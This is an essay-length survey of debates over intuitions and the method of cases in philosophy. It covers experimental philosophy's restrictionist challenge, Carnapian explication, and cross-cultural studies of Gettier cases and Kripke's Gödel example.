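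Cappelen, in *X-Phi without Intuitions?*, replies that the change of word leaves the experimenters without a target. He imagines Nora, who bites into a strawberry ice cream and says "This is delicious!" After years of work on the subject, Cappelen holds that her judgment is simply true, not just true relative to some standard of taste. He says that a survey of undergraduates in New Jersey and Hong Kong would not change his mind, because it would not address his reasons. So the experimenters have to say which judgments their surveys do bear on. If they mean verdicts that philosophers reach quickly and without reasons, Cappelen answers that he has looked for these in the texts and found none.

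One of his examples is Stewart Cohen's airport case, from 1999. Mary and John have an important meeting at the Chicago airport and want to know whether a flight from Los Angeles stops there. They overhear another passenger, Smith, say after checking his itinerary that he knows it does. Mary remarks that the itinerary could contain a misprint, and the two agree that Smith does not really know. Cohen considers several answers rather than announcing a verdict, beginning with the idea that Mary and John are too strict and that Smith does know. If so, he reasons, they should be able to say that Smith knows the flight stops in Chicago but that they still need to check. Cohen finds it hard to make sense of such a remark, and this counts against the answer.

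The example shows that Cohen reasoned about the case as a whole. But he relies partly on how a sentence sounds ("To my ear"), and he gives no argument that it is odd. An experimenter could ask other people whether the sentence sounds odd to them, and whether it still does after they read about a passenger whose itinerary really was misprinted. So the restrictionists' challenge does apply to this text, though to less of it than they claimed.

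Experimenters have also begun to test whether arguments influence verdicts. Horvath describes a 2017 study in which Wysocki gave people a Gettier case about a stopped clock, together with an argument for or against saying that the person in it knows. Neither argument had a significant effect, which might suggest that philosophers' arguments only rationalise what intuition has already decided. Horvath and Alex Wiegmann replicated this result, but they noticed that Wysocki's argument for knowledge was a bad one, appealing only to the usefulness of the belief. When they tried a better argument for knowledge, the answers differed clearly from those of people who had read the argument against it. In a second experiment, which used three Gettier cases and presented the arguments as a conversation between friends, the arguments again influenced the verdicts.

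These results remove one reason to think that the arguments have no effect on people's verdicts, but they do not show that the philosophers who accepted Gettier's verdict did so because of an argument. They also give restrictionists a new worry, since the arguments for and against attributing knowledge cannot both move readers towards the truth.

Horvath recommends that philosophers almost always argue for their verdicts, because colleagues can answer stated reasons, whereas debates between people with opposite intuitions tend to end in stalemate. Restrictionists have no reason to reject this advice.

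### Everyday judgment and strange cases

Williamson's defence covers the verdicts for which nobody has an argument. He denies that intuitions are a special kind of evidence and treats verdicts on cases as ordinary applications of concepts. A juror who concludes that a witness did not know who was driving applies the concept of knowledge without a definition, and so does a philosopher who concludes that Smith does not know. If the variation in verdicts about Smith were a reason to distrust this way of judging, it would also be a reason to distrust the juror and the experimenters' own judgments about evidence. Williamson calls this general doubt "judgment scepticism" and takes it as a sign that the challenge has gone too far.

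The restrictionists answer that they can doubt the philosopher and trust the juror, because philosophers' cases are unlike everyday ones. Weinberg wrote in 2007 that philosophers' practice sets no limits on how "esoteric, unusual, farfetched, or generally outlandish" a case may be, and mentioned people who split in two, fuse or teleport. A skill can be excellent in familiar situations and useless in such cases. A worker who sorts bottles at a plant where every glass bottle is green and every plastic bottle is clear may never make a mistake and still have no settled way of sorting a green plastic bottle, because she has never had to decide whether she sorts by colour or by material. The everyday use of "know" may be just as unsettled for what Machery calls atypical cases, such as Gettier's.

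Machery objected to Cappelen's orange elephant example on the grounds that an elephant's colour is often irrelevant to the judgment we are making about it. In *Experimental Philosophy Without Intuitions*, Cappelen answers with a case in which seven orange elephants walk into a room, and asks how many of the elephants in the room are now orange. The colour matters here, and the question is still easy. For a hard but ordinary case, he points to John Perry, who once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag, until he realised that he was the shopper. Philosophers have argued for decades about what exactly Perry came to believe then. Cappelen suspects that Weinberg's real target is difficult cases, and we already knew without experiments that people are less reliable about those.

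Atypicality is a better criterion than strangeness. The worker's record gives little reason to trust her judgement of a bottle that has only some of the features she has always found together. Orange elephants are strange, but they don't separate any features that counting depends on. By this criterion, Williamson's defence covers many philosophical cases but not all. Everyday life provides some practice with Gettier cases, since clocks stop and most people have at some time been right by accident. But nobody has practised judging which of two people is the original after a person has split in two.

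Horvath suggests that experimenters could instead pick out the doubtful judgments by their role, since philosophers use them to support claims about what is possible. But using a verdict this way does not make it less likely to be right. If a man who reads a stopped clock does not know the time, it is correct to say so in a seminar as well as in a kitchen. The role affects how much harm a mistake can do, since a mistake in the kitchen may make someone late, while one in the seminar may lead philosophers to abandon a true theory.

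### Knowledge and the reading of minds

Williamson's defence leaves open which everyday ability produces the verdicts. Nagel argued in 2012 that verdicts about knowledge in cases like Gettier's come from what psychologists call "mind-reading", the ordinary capacity to work out what other people believe, want and know. We use it, for example, when we realise that a colleague does not know that a meeting has moved. Mind-reading can combine a large amount of information quickly, without our noticing how, whereas explicit reasoning goes one step at a time because we can hold only a little in mind at once. A reader may have to reason to follow Gettier's story, but the last step, in which Smith comes to seem ignorant, does not require a definition of knowledge.

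Mortensen and Nagel compare two people who classify a crime. One has just learned that a misdemeanour is a crime with a maximum sentence of a year or less, and reasons that a crime with a maximum of 180 days must be one. The other, a paralegal, may classify the same crime correctly without thinking of the definition. Everybody classifies cases of knowledge as the paralegal classifies crimes, but without an agreed definition to fall back on. Philosophers therefore need cases to search for the definition or to rule out bad candidates.

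If lay people and philosophers use the same capacity to judge cases, a philosopher who consults her own verdict is running a small experiment on herself, and surveys should broadly agree with her. Nagel can then explain some of the variation in survey answers as noise. Philosophers read a story closely because they care about what follows from it, while paid or bored participants may miss a detail. Suppose 90% of attentive readers say Smith does not know, and 30% of participants are inattentive and answer at random. Then 78% of all participants will say he does not know, and two groups that differ only in attention will appear to differ in their verdicts.

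Other differences may come from the way researchers collected the results. Wesley Buckwalter and Stephen Stich, who reported differences between men's and women's verdicts, had asked other experimenters to send them any findings of this kind. By the usual standard in psychology, about five in every hundred comparisons between groups that don't differ will still show a significant difference. Mortensen and Nagel object that such a collection means little unless we know how many comparisons found no difference.

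However, random answers from inattentive participants can pull a majority towards an even split but never past it, so they cannot explain why most members of one group say that Smith knows and most members of another say that he does not. Weinberg, Nichols and Stich reported such a reversal in 2001. Mortensen and Nagel reply by citing later studies that did not reproduce it, so their defence depends on the experiments as much as the challenge does.

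Even a capacity that everyone shares can mislead everyone, as vision does with the Müller-Lyer lines. Mind-reading has known faults, such as the tendency of people who have learned a fact to overestimate how obvious it was to others, and the reader of a Gettier story always knows more than its main character. Nagel's account also covers only verdicts about knowledge and similar states of mind. Mortensen and Nagel accept that only people with the right theoretical training may be able to judge some questions, such as when several things make up a further thing.

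### Whether questionnaires collect the right judgments

Some defenders accept that survey answers vary but deny that these answers are the judgments philosophers use. Some of them argue that trained philosophers judge better than the lay people experimenters usually ask, while others focus on the answers themselves.

Kirk Ludwig holds that the relevant judgments express only a person's competence with the concepts involved, whereas an answer on a questionnaire may come from a guess, a misreading or a wish to please the experimenter. Horvath replies that people can rarely tell from the inside whether a judgment of theirs comes purely from competence. If participants cannot tell, neither can philosophers, who then cannot know whether their own verdicts meet Ludwig's standard. Cappelen argues that experimenters who say their surveys measure conceptual competence have to show that participants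 rely on it alone, and he finds that none has tried. Ludwig's distinction therefore helps neither side until someone finds a way to test which judgments come purely from competence.

Antti Kauppinen's reply, that philosophy needs considered answers rather than quick ones, is easier to test. If he is right, the irrelevant influences should weaken as people think harder. Horvath cites studies in which more reflective participants were just as susceptible to them. But Mortensen and Nagel cite an experiment by Ángel Pinillos and colleagues on the Knobe effect, in which people say that a businessman intentionally caused a side effect he foresaw and did not care about if it was harmful, but not if it was beneficial. More reflective and better informed people were less likely to answer this way. So reflection seems to help with some judgments and not with others.

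A supporter of Kauppinen could say that no questionnaire allows enough reflection, since philosophers discuss a case for months. Experimenters could answer this by letting participants discuss the cases for a few weeks before asking them again. If the order of the cases still affected their answers, Kauppinen's reply would face a serious problem. The reply would become empty if its supporters then refused to count any unstable answer as considered.

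Ernest Sosa suggests that people who give different answers may have read the story differently or have different concepts. An experimenter can easily check the first possibility by asking participants who Smith thinks will get the job and whose coins make his belief true, and setting aside those who answer incorrectly. A dispute about Gödel and Schmidt shows why this check matters. Machery and colleagues reported in 2004 that Chinese participants were more likely than Westerners to say that people who use "Gödel" are talking about Schmidt. Other researchers objected that the question was ambiguous. Barry Lam later gave Cantonese speakers similar but less ambiguous cases in their own language and found no difference between them and Westerners. Lam changed both the wording and the language, so his result does not show which change mattered.

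It is harder to confirm that people have different concepts. Horvath thinks it strange to credit people with different concepts of knowledge because they disagree about a few imaginary cases, when some of them may have made a mistake. But the two explanations make different predictions. Someone with a different concept should apply it consistently across many cases and stand by her answer once she understands the details, whereas someone who has made a mistake should tend to withdraw her answer when a friend points out what she missed.

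The reply fails for order effects, because random assignment spreads people with different concepts across both groups. Reading one story might change how someone uses the word "know" for the next few minutes, but philosophers who read cases one after another would then have the same problem.

### Clarifying a concept or finding out about the world

The strength of these defences depends on whether the aim is to find out what knowledge is or to clarify the concept of knowledge. Deutsch takes philosophers to be studying knowledge itself. His point is a good one for that purpose, because an argument that Smith does not know can be sound even if most people reject its conclusion. It has much less force for someone who wants to find out what people mean by "know", because the answers of those who reject the conclusion are evidence of what they mean.

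She might ask people for their general principles instead of their verdicts. But in the 1930s the Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess asked people without philosophical training to define truth, and they did not agree on a theory. Mortensen and Nagel reply that people may share a theory of truth without being able to state it, just as they follow rules of grammar they cannot state. Their shared theory would show in how they apply the word "true" to particular cases. So the method of cases suits the study of concepts well, even if Horvath is right that philosophers should prefer argument when they study other things.

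Nagel's account is most useful here, because if everyone applies "know" using one capacity, a philosopher's own verdicts are good evidence of how others apply it, and she does not have to show that the capacity is right about knowledge. Billy Dunaway and colleagues took six questions from four well-known papers whose results had been described as surprising, and asked 200 professional philosophers to predict how lay people had answered, leaving out any question they recognised. Depending on the question, between 77.3% and 95.8% predicted correctly. In linguistics, formal experiments have confirmed at least 95% of linguists' own judgments about which sentences are grammatical. Neither finding shows that a philosopher could predict how many people would dissent, or whether the order of the cases would affect their answers.

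Clarification may also aim to improve a concept, and then arguments matter more than current usage. *Concept Revision, Concept Application and the Role of Intuitions in Gettier Cases* (Sękowski 2022) uses football to illustrate the difference between applying a concept and revising it. Two spectators who accept the rule that the whole ball must cross the line can argue about whether it did. Officials of FIFA, the sport's governing body, can agree about where the ball was and argue about whether to change the rule, for example because referees would make fewer mistakes if touching the line were enough. Likewise, a philosopher who points out that Smith was right by luck may be applying an accepted concept of knowledge or proposing that we adopt one that excludes beliefs that are true by luck.

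Sękowski concludes that Deutsch has not removed intuitions from Gettier's argument, since the principle about luck still needs support from intuitions about what knowledge requires. He thinks such intuitions are poor evidence about a concept already in use, but can be good evidence when the aim is to revise the concept, if they come from people immersed in the philosophical discussion, who know what they need the concept for. The comparison with football suggests a limit to this. FIFA can change what counts as a goal because players and referees accept its authority, but philosophers have no such authority over the word "know". They can agree on how to use it among themselves, and a survey would not show that they had chosen badly. But if they report conclusions about knowledge to people who use the word in the old way, they need to say that they have changed its meaning.

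## The view that cases are a starting point to be revised

Rudolf Carnap recommended that philosophers revise their concepts, as he thought scientists often do. He called the method explication and described it in the opening chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). An explicator starts from ordinary verdicts about cases, replaces the ordinary concept with a more exact one, and gives up some of the verdicts if the new concept is worth the loss. A conflict with an ordinary verdict therefore doesn't refute the new concept, just as nobody could refute a new goal-line rule in football by pointing to a shot that the old rule counted differently.

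### From explicandum to explicatum

Carnap called the concept to be replaced the explicandum and its replacement the explicatum. Before proposing a replacement, the explicator has to make clear which concept she is starting from. She might say that by "salt" she means what people put on food, not the wide class of substances that chemists call salts, or that she is interested in "true" as it applies to statements and reports, not as in "a true friend". These remarks only identify the explicandum. The explicatum for salt would be sodium chloride, and for "true" Carnap suggested Alfred Tarski's definition of truth for the sentences of a formal language.

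Carnap also held that such remarks are clear enough for practical purposes if a listener can correctly predict how the speaker would apply the word in most simple, ordinary cases. He complained that philosophers often skip this step and start answering questions such as "What is causality?" or "What is justice?" at once. Someone who asks what knowledge is could mean knowing that something is so, knowing a person or knowing how to swim, and a few examples would remove the doubt. As De Benedetto (2023) describes this step, the explicator states some positive and negative instances of the concept. These are case judgments, but the explicator uses them to tell listeners what she is talking about.

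Because the explicandum is inexact, the problem of replacing it is inexact too. Carnap concluded that it makes no good sense to ask whether an explicatum is correct. We can only ask how satisfactory it is and whether another would be better. He set four requirements for an explicatum.

1. Similarity: people can use the explicatum in most of the cases in which they have used the explicandum. Close similarity is unnecessary, and Carnap permitted considerable differences.
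2. Exactness: exact rules, such as a definition, govern the use of the explicatum and connect it with a system of scientific concepts.
3. Fruitfulness: the explicatum helps people to formulate many general statements, which are empirical laws for concepts about the world and theorems for logical concepts.
4. Simplicity: the explicatum is as simple as the other three requirements permit.

In one of Carnap's examples, the explicandum is "warmer", understood as how things feel, and the explicatum is temperature. *Does Experimental Philosophy Have a Role to Play in Carnapian Explication?* (Pinder 2017) explains how temperature meets the requirements. Things that feel warmer usually have a higher temperature, thermometers provide exact rules for applying the concept, and temperature occurs in simple laws about gases. But a cellar may feel warm in winter and cool in summer although its temperature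 is the same. Carnap observed that in such cases we have become used to relying on the scientific concept instead of the older one.

### How zoologists replaced "fish"

Carnap thought that before there was a science of zoology, "fish" meant roughly an animal that lives in water. Zoologists kept the word but gave it a narrower meaning, which Carnap called "Piscis" to avoid confusion. A member of Piscis is a cold-blooded vertebrate that lives in water and has gills throughout its life. Trout and herring fall under both concepts. Whales and seals fall under only the older one, because they are warm-blooded and breathe air. A frog is not a member of Piscis either, since it loses the gills it had as a tadpole.

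Zoologists gave up the verdict that a whale is a fish because animals that live in water have few other properties in common. We cannot tell from the fact that an animal lives in water whether it has a backbone, breathes air or suckles its young, but we can if we know that it belongs to Piscis. We can also expect what we find in one member of Piscis to hold for many others. In Carnap's terms, Piscis is more fruitful because it occurs in more general truths.

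Exactness alone would not have justified the change. Carnap pointed out that zoologists could have defined a wider concept just as exactly, one that included whales and seals and was much more similar to what people already meant. But that concept would have been of little use for stating general truths about animals.

Carnap held that people who called whales fish were using the word correctly, given what it meant. Zoologists' discoveries about animals gave them a reason to change the rules for using the word, but did not refute an old opinion about whales. Justus (2011), in *Carnap on concept determination*, notes that the example is now dated, because biologists today exclude mammals mainly on grounds of descent. Carnap would have readily accepted a further revision, since he did not claim that Piscis was the final or only right replacement for "fish".

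### What a contrary verdict costs

Gettier needed only one case because the definition he attacked was meant to cover every possible case of knowledge. An explication is a recommendation to use a certain concept, and people can reasonably accept a recommendation despite a known drawback. Suppose a philosopher proposes to use "knowledge" for justified true belief. The verdict that Smith does not know who will get the job shows that her concept differs from the ordinary one in one type of case, so it counts against her proposal on the requirement of similarity. She can reply that the proposal does well enough on the other requirements to make up for this. In the same way, the verdict that a thermostat is not an agent counts against a definition of "agent" that includes thermostats, but does not refute it.

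No single verdict is enough to reject a proposal, but the verdicts together still have a good deal of force. A definition of "fish" that excluded trout, herring and cod would fail the similarity requirement, because people could no longer use it in most cases where they had used the old word. In explication, then, case judgments both identify the explicandum and show how far a proposed replacement departs from it.

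Explication can also explain why a set of convincing verdicts leads to an absurd result. Carnap's main example was confirmation, the support that evidence gives to a hypothesis. Rain seems to support the claim "it is raining and the moon is made of cheese", since it shows that half of the claim is true. It also seems obvious that evidence for a claim is evidence for whatever follows from it. But the claim implies that the moon is made of cheese, so rain would support that too. Carl Hempel showed in 1945 that plausible assumptions of this kind make every statement confirm every other.

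The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* sets out Carnap's solution, which replaces the vague concept with two exact ones. Evidence confirms a hypothesis in the absolute sense if the hypothesis's probability given the evidence is above some chosen threshold, and in the incremental sense if the evidence raises the hypothesis's probability. If the threshold is 50%, a positive test that raises the probability that a patient has a rare disease from 1% to 15% confirms the diagnosis incrementally but not absolutely. In the story about the moon, the rain raises the probability of the combined claim and so confirms it incrementally, but the claim remains far too improbable to be confirmed absolutely. Only absolute confirmation always passes from a claim to what follows from it. Both verdicts about support were reasonable, but they concerned different concepts. Even Carnap admitted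 in 1962 that he had not always kept the two apart in the first edition of his book.

### When a simple theory outweighs a verdict

Carnap would let a philosopher replace the ordinary concept of knowledge. Weatherson's *What Good are Counterexamples?* (2003) makes the bolder suggestion that the ordinary concept may already be justified true belief, and that most of us are wrong about Smith. Weatherson does not deny that Smith seems not to know, but this impression could persist even though it is mistaken, as the Müller-Lyer illusion does.

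Weatherson begins by comparing ethics with the theory of knowledge. Many people feel that it would be wrong to punish an innocent person even when doing so would produce the most well-being, but few philosophers think this feeling alone refutes utilitarianism. In the theory of knowledge, by contrast, philosophers have dropped dozens of accounts because each gave the wrong answer about some case. Weatherson thinks that either an important difference between the subjects justifies treating cases differently or somebody is making a mistake, and he believes those who reject a theory because of a case are usually the ones mistaken.

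Weatherson proposes four criteria for judging a theory. Counterexamples count against it, but strong intuitions count for more than weak ones, and ordinary cases for more than fantastic ones. The theory should not have unacceptable consequences, such as making the best decision depend on how someone describes the options. It should pick out something theoretically important, as "star" does now that it includes the sun. It should also be simple. The definition of knowledge as justified true belief does badly on counterexamples, but Weatherson thinks that it does better than its rivals on the other three criteria, and that this may be enough. He still requires a theory to be reformist rather than revolutionary, so nobody could defend the simple theory that a person knows every truth as long as that person exists.

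A theory's defender can also weaken a counterexample by explaining why the verdict against the theory seems right. Gilbert Ryle thought that an innocent action such as scratching one's head is neither voluntary nor involuntary. Paul Grice replied that it is voluntary, but that we would seldom say so, because calling an action voluntary suggests something was wrong with it. In Grice's view, Ryle mistook the oddness of the remark for falsehood.

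Nothing comparable is available for Smith. People think it false, not just odd, to say that he knows, and Weatherson accepts that a defender of the old definition still has to explain why so many people are misled. It is also doubtful that justified true belief is the more fruitful concept. Smith will lose his reason for thinking that the winner has ten coins as soon as he learns that Jones did not get the job, whereas someone who had counted the winner's coins would not. A concept that separates these two people helps to predict whose beliefs will survive new information, but justified true belief groups them together. Weatherson considers it possible, though perhaps not likely, that we should keep the definition. His general point, that a good theory can be a reason to think a verdict mistaken, does not depend on this example.

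Weatherson and Carnap disagree about whales. In Weatherson's view, people who called whales fish made a conceptual mistake. They could have discovered the mistake without learning anything new about whales, by noticing that living in water was not the most important thing most fish had in common. This presupposes that a word can refer to an important property that its speakers have not yet identified. If it can, a survey cannot settle whether Smith knows, even if everybody agrees about him. If Carnap is right, the survey may well settle how the word currently applies, and a philosopher who dislikes the answer has to propose a new use.

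### Strawson's objection that explication changes the subject

Weatherson claims to describe the concept we already have, so he can say that he is still talking about knowledge. Carnap proposes a replacement, and P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that an exact scientific concept does not help someone who seeks philosophical understanding of an everyday one. He compared offering such a concept to offering a physiology textbook to a person who says with a sigh that he wishes he understood the human heart. Strawson argued that the language of science cannot replace the language of the kitchen, the law courts and the novel, so to lay down rules for new concepts is "to change the subject" and leave the old puzzles unsolved.

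Strawson wanted philosophers to describe the principles we already follow when we use our concepts. He later compared this task to a grammarian's, which is to state the rules fluent speakers follow without thinking. On this view, verdicts about cases are the main evidence, just as speakers' sense of what sounds right is the main evidence for the grammarian.

Carnap replied that explication requires less than Strawson supposed. The explicatum only has to be more precise than the explicandum, and it may belong to a more exact part of ordinary language. He also saw no sharp boundary between natural and constructed languages, since scientific language had become precise gradually. Above all, he thought that many philosophical problems arise from the vagueness and ambiguity of ordinary words. A philosopher who makes such a problem disappear by using a more exact language has not avoided it, because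 the problem was only a confusion.

The reply is convincing where a confusion of this kind exists. Someone who has distinguished the two senses of confirmation needs no further answer about the rain and the moon. The reply is less convincing when people care about the answer to the original question. A woman who asks whether she acted freely when she left her family may want to know whether she deserves blame. An exact concept of freedom that has no bearing on blame would not help her, however useful psychologists found it. Carnap's requirement of similarity is the natural way to address this problem, but it concerns only how many cases the two concepts share. An explicatum could apply in most of the same cases as "free" and still lack the connection with blame that made her question matter.

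Justus finds common ground between Carnap and Strawson. We have to clarify a concept before explicating it, and one way to do so is to describe ordinary usage carefully, as Strawson recommended. Carnap argued in the 1950s that linguists could test claims about what a word means by examining how its users respond to questions about it.

### What experiments can add

Justus distinguishes describing the concepts we have from improving them. He accepts intuitions as one source of evidence for describing concepts, alongside studies of usage and of how the mind represents concepts. For improving concepts, he thinks that intuitions have a poor record and that explication should replace them.

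Shepherd and Justus (2015), in *X-Phi and Carnapian Explication*, use this distinction to give experiments a role, which they call explication preparation. Experimenters can find out where a concept is vague, whether one word covers several concepts, which influences bias people's verdicts, and which features are central. Shepherd and Justus draw on the results to argue against requiring an explicatum to closely resemble the everyday concept. For example, studies suggest that the everyday notion of an innate trait combines the ideas that the trait is hard to change, that it is typical of the species, and that it has a purpose. Living things often have traits that fit only some of these ideas, so an explicatum that preserved all three would be of little use to biologists.

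Shepherd and Justus also criticise experimental philosophers who move directly from people's verdicts about cases to a theory. Surveys indicate that people are readier to say that someone knew about a side effect when it was harmful than when it was beneficial. Some researchers have concluded that whether a person knows something may depend on the moral status of what she does. Shepherd and Justus reply that such findings show how people use the concept of knowledge. Even after removing every source of bias, experimenters would need a further argument to show that people ought to use it this way.

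Pinder doubts that explication preparation would make much difference. In his view, an explicator begins with a theoretical need, constructs a concept to meet it and evaluates the result, rather than going through the ordinary concept and deciding which parts to keep. His example is the word "planet". Until 2006 it had nine standard instances but no agreed definition. Astronomers had by then found objects beyond Neptune about the size of Pluto, and they needed a principled way to classify them. The International Astronomical Union decided that a planet must orbit a star but not another planet, must be large enough for gravity to have made it a sphere but too small for fusion, and must have cleared its orbit of debris. Pluto failed the last condition. That Pluto is a planet had been among the most secure verdicts about the word, and no survey of what people meant by it would have helped astronomers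 decide the matter.

Koch, in *Carnapian Explications, Experimental Philosophy, and Fruitful Concepts*, defends explication preparation on two grounds. An explicatum should replace the explicandum only if it is an improvement, and nobody can know that it is one without examining the explicandum too. Moreover, the discovery that a concept is defective is often what motivates people to replace it. Koch's example comes from Davide Fassio and Robin McKenna, who think that the ordinary concept of knowledge includes two principles:

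- If two people have the same evidence for something, either both are in a position to know it or neither is.
- It is rational for a person to act on something if and only if she knows it.

Two passengers have read the same timetable, which says that their train stops at the next town. If it does not, one will be late for lunch and the other will miss an operation. It is rational for the first to rely on the timetable, but the second should ask the guard. The principle about action therefore implies that only the first knows that the train stops there, while the principle about evidence rules this out because both have the same evidence. Fassio and McKenna resolve the conflict by giving up the principle about evidence. Many philosophers would object that the ordinary concept of knowledge never contained both principles, and Koch points out that questionnaires are a good way to find out whether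 it does.

Astronomers revised "planet" because they had discovered objects that their old list did not cover, whereas the case for revising "knowledge" rests on a claim about how people already use the word. Koch's defence is therefore sound for projects of the second kind, which include much of philosophy. But Pinder has a point even about these projects, because finding that two principles conflict does not tell us which to keep.

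Pinder thinks that one way for an explicatum to be fruitful is for the relevant researchers to adopt it, since shared concepts help a community make progress. Experimenters could therefore take on another task, investigating part of what makes researchers adopt a concept by asking how well a proposed concept captures the central features of the old one. Koch objects that Pinder confuses a concept's theoretical success with its practical success. A community may ignore a good concept, or adopt a poor one because an influential journal insists on it. Koch allows only that adoption may be a reliable sign of fruitfulness. Another drawback of Pinder's question is that it favours concepts close to the old one. Fishermen and sailors would probably have said that a concept of fish that excluded whales left out something important.

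Andow (2020), in *Fully experimental conceptual engineering*, goes further than any of them. Conceptual engineering means assessing and improving concepts, and explication is one form of it. Most writers have armchair philosophers say what a concept ought to do, while experimenters supply information about the old concept and its proposed replacements. Andow argues that experimenters could do the whole job. If some group's considered commitments determine what a concept ought to do, or at least reliably indicate it, experimenters can study that group. If no group's commitments do either, nobody can find out what the concept ought to do, and there is no point in trying to engineer it.

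One might reply that we already rely on our own standards when we choose which groups to study. Andow answers that these standards are the commitments of a group we belong to, so experimenters can study them too. He may be right that this is possible, and he does not claim that it is always advisable. But his argument allows the relevant commitments to be well thought out. If a group reached its view of what "knowledge" should do through years of argument, experimenters could record that view with a survey, but the group would have done the philosophical work.

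### Whether explication escapes the restrictionist challenge

An explicator still has to judge whether her new concept is similar enough to the old one, which requires knowing how people apply the old one. If their verdicts change with the order in which they see the cases, her estimate of similarity may change too. Explication makes the problem restrictionists have raised much smaller but does not remove it.

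One reason is that similarity depends on many cases. Suppose an explicator compares the two concepts on fifty cases, and verdicts on five of them are unstable. However those five turn out, the measured agreement changes by at most ten percentage points. But if a Gettier-style refutation rests on one of the five, its success may depend on which story readers saw first. Carnap also asked for agreement in most of the cases in which people have actually used the concept, and these are rarely the strange cases that Machery distrusts. The method therefore does not require an explicator to preserve the ordinary concept's treatment of people who split in two.

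Another reason is that an explicator can state which concept she means. If two communities apply "knowledge" differently, as some experimenters have reported, she can choose one of the uses as her explicandum and defend the choice by explaining what she hopes to do with the result. Machery asks for this kind of reason in his argument from parochialism. She would need experiments, however, to support a claim that everyone shares the concept she chose.

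Jennifer Nado would weaken the tie to verdicts further. Andow reports that she thinks a new concept needs to resemble the old one only in its function. If the main function of the concept of knowledge is to identify people whose word we can rely on, a replacement that does this well is acceptable even if it reverses many verdicts. But we then have to establish what the function is, and Nado proposes to learn about it from the psychology of how people apply the concept, so their verdicts again serve as evidence.

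The choice of a revised concept now depends mostly on its fruitfulness. Zoologists could test the fruitfulness of Piscis by examining animals to see whether the generalisations held. Shepherd and Justus point out that Carnap did not say how to understand fruitfulness for concepts that tell us what we ought to do or believe. They suggest that a better concept of justified belief might improve how scientists reason with statistics, which people could test by counting errors. Other writers measure fruitfulness by whether a concept helps to answer significant questions, but for justice or moral responsibility, we have to judge which questions are significant. A restrictionist can reasonably ask whether these judgments are any more stable than the verdicts about cases.

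## Do case judgments differ between cultures and groups?

An explicator has to choose between two communities' uses of "knowledge" only if the communities use the word differently. The idea that they do comes mainly from an experiment with New Jersey students published in 2001. Researchers who repeated it did not get the same result. A second early experiment, about proper names, has held up better.

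### The stolen Buick

Weinberg, Nichols and Stich (2001), in *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, gave short stories to undergraduates at Rutgers University. In their Gettier case, Bob thinks his friend Jill drives an American car because she has driven a Buick for many years. He does not know that someone stole the Buick and that Jill replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. The students had to say whether Bob really knows that Jill drives an American car or only believes it.

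| Students' background | Really knows | Only believes | Share answering "really knows" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western | 17 | 49 | 26% |
| East Asian | 13 | 10 | 57% |
| Indian subcontinent | 14 | 9 | 61% |

Weinberg and his colleagues had predicted the difference between Western and East Asian students. The psychologist Richard Nisbett and others had reported that East Asians tend to classify things by similarity, while Westerners pay more attention to causes. Bob's belief closely resembles ordinary knowledge, but the car that gave him his evidence is not the car that makes his belief true. People who go by similarity should therefore be more likely to say that he knows. The researchers had made no prediction about students of Indian, Pakistani or Bangladeshi descent and analysed their answers only after seeing the East Asian result, so this second difference deserves less confidence.

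The groups were also very small. Of the 23 East Asian students, 13 said that Bob knows. If two of those 13 had answered differently, most of the group would have agreed with the philosophers. Even if the 23 were a random sample of some larger population, the share of that population who would say that Bob knows could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 77%.

The significance figures make the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is. The researchers used Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least as lopsided as the observed one. Their appendix instead gives the probability of exactly the observed split. Recalculating from their counts raises the figure for Western and East Asian students from 0.006 to about 0.01, still below the usual threshold of 0.05. But in another story, a man correctly identifies a zebra at a zoo although he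 could not have told it from a cleverly painted mule. For that story, the figure for Western and Indian students rises from just under 0.05 to 0.13, so chance could easily explain the difference.

The researchers suspected that East Asians also care more than Westerners about whether a community approves of a way of forming beliefs, and they tested this with versions of Truetemp. When a falling rock had altered the man's brain so that he was always right about the temperature, 32% of 189 Western students and 12% of 25 East Asian students said that he really knows the temperature. When scientists sent by the elders of his community had altered it, the shares were 35% of 217 and 25% of 20, and the difference was no longer significant. But the East Asian percentages represent only three and five students, so they give little support to a theory about how a culture thinks.

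Weinberg and his colleagues also approached adults in the streets of New Brunswick and compared those who had never attended college with those who had. In one case, a man believes that nicotine alone does not cause cancer, on evidence that tobacco companies could have faked but did not. Half of the 24 people without college said that he knows this, but only 17% of the 35 with college did. To check whether some groups use "know" for merely feeling sure, the researchers asked every group about a man who has a "special feeling" that a coin will land heads and turns out to be right. Almost nobody said that he knew, so the differences probably did not arise from that use of the word. The researchers thought that people everywhere might share a core notion of knowledge.

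### Later tests of the Gettier result

Hamid Seyedsayamdost, Minsun Kim with Yuan Yuan, and Jennifer Nagel with two colleagues published new tests of these findings in 2013 and 2015. Knobe's *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Robust Across Demographic Differences* reports that they found no cultural differences in judgments about Gettier cases or the Truetemp, zebra and nicotine cases. The entry for *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions* in FORRT's online atlas of replications lists Kim and Yuan's attempt to reproduce the Buick result as failed.

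Failing to find a difference does not prove that there is none, and how much it tells us depends on the size of the study. Kim and Yuan had 140 participants. If about half were in each group, they had about a 97% chance of getting a statistically significant result for a true gap of 31 percentage points, the size of the original one. The original gap was therefore very probably an overestimate, though they could have missed a gap of five or ten points.

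Machery and colleagues then found evidence of agreement when they gave two Gettier cases to people from four cultures. Participants in all four tended to deny knowledge. *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia* (Machery, Stich and colleagues) extended the work to 2,230 participants. Stich, one of the three people who reported the original difference, took part in both studies, which provide the best evidence against it.

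Even if people in different cultures tend to make the same judgments, people within a culture may still disagree. A quarter of the Western students in the Buick study said that Bob knows, and Machery's argument from dogmatism applies to this disagreement as much as to disagreement between cultures.

### Gödel and Schmidt in Hong Kong

Kripke's story about Gödel produced the more durable difference. Machery, Mallon and colleagues (2004), in *Semantics, cross-cultural style*, added a speaker, John, who learned in college that Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic and has heard nothing else about him. As in Kripke's version, Schmidt proved the theorem, and Gödel got hold of the manuscript and claimed the credit. Participants judged whether John, when he uses the name "Gödel", is talking about the person who discovered the incompleteness of arithmetic or the person who claimed the credit.

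The first answer fits descriptivism, the theory of names that Kripke was attacking. The second fits his causal-historical view. On that view, a name refers to the person who was first given it, because each later speaker picked it up from an earlier one in a chain that leads back to that person.

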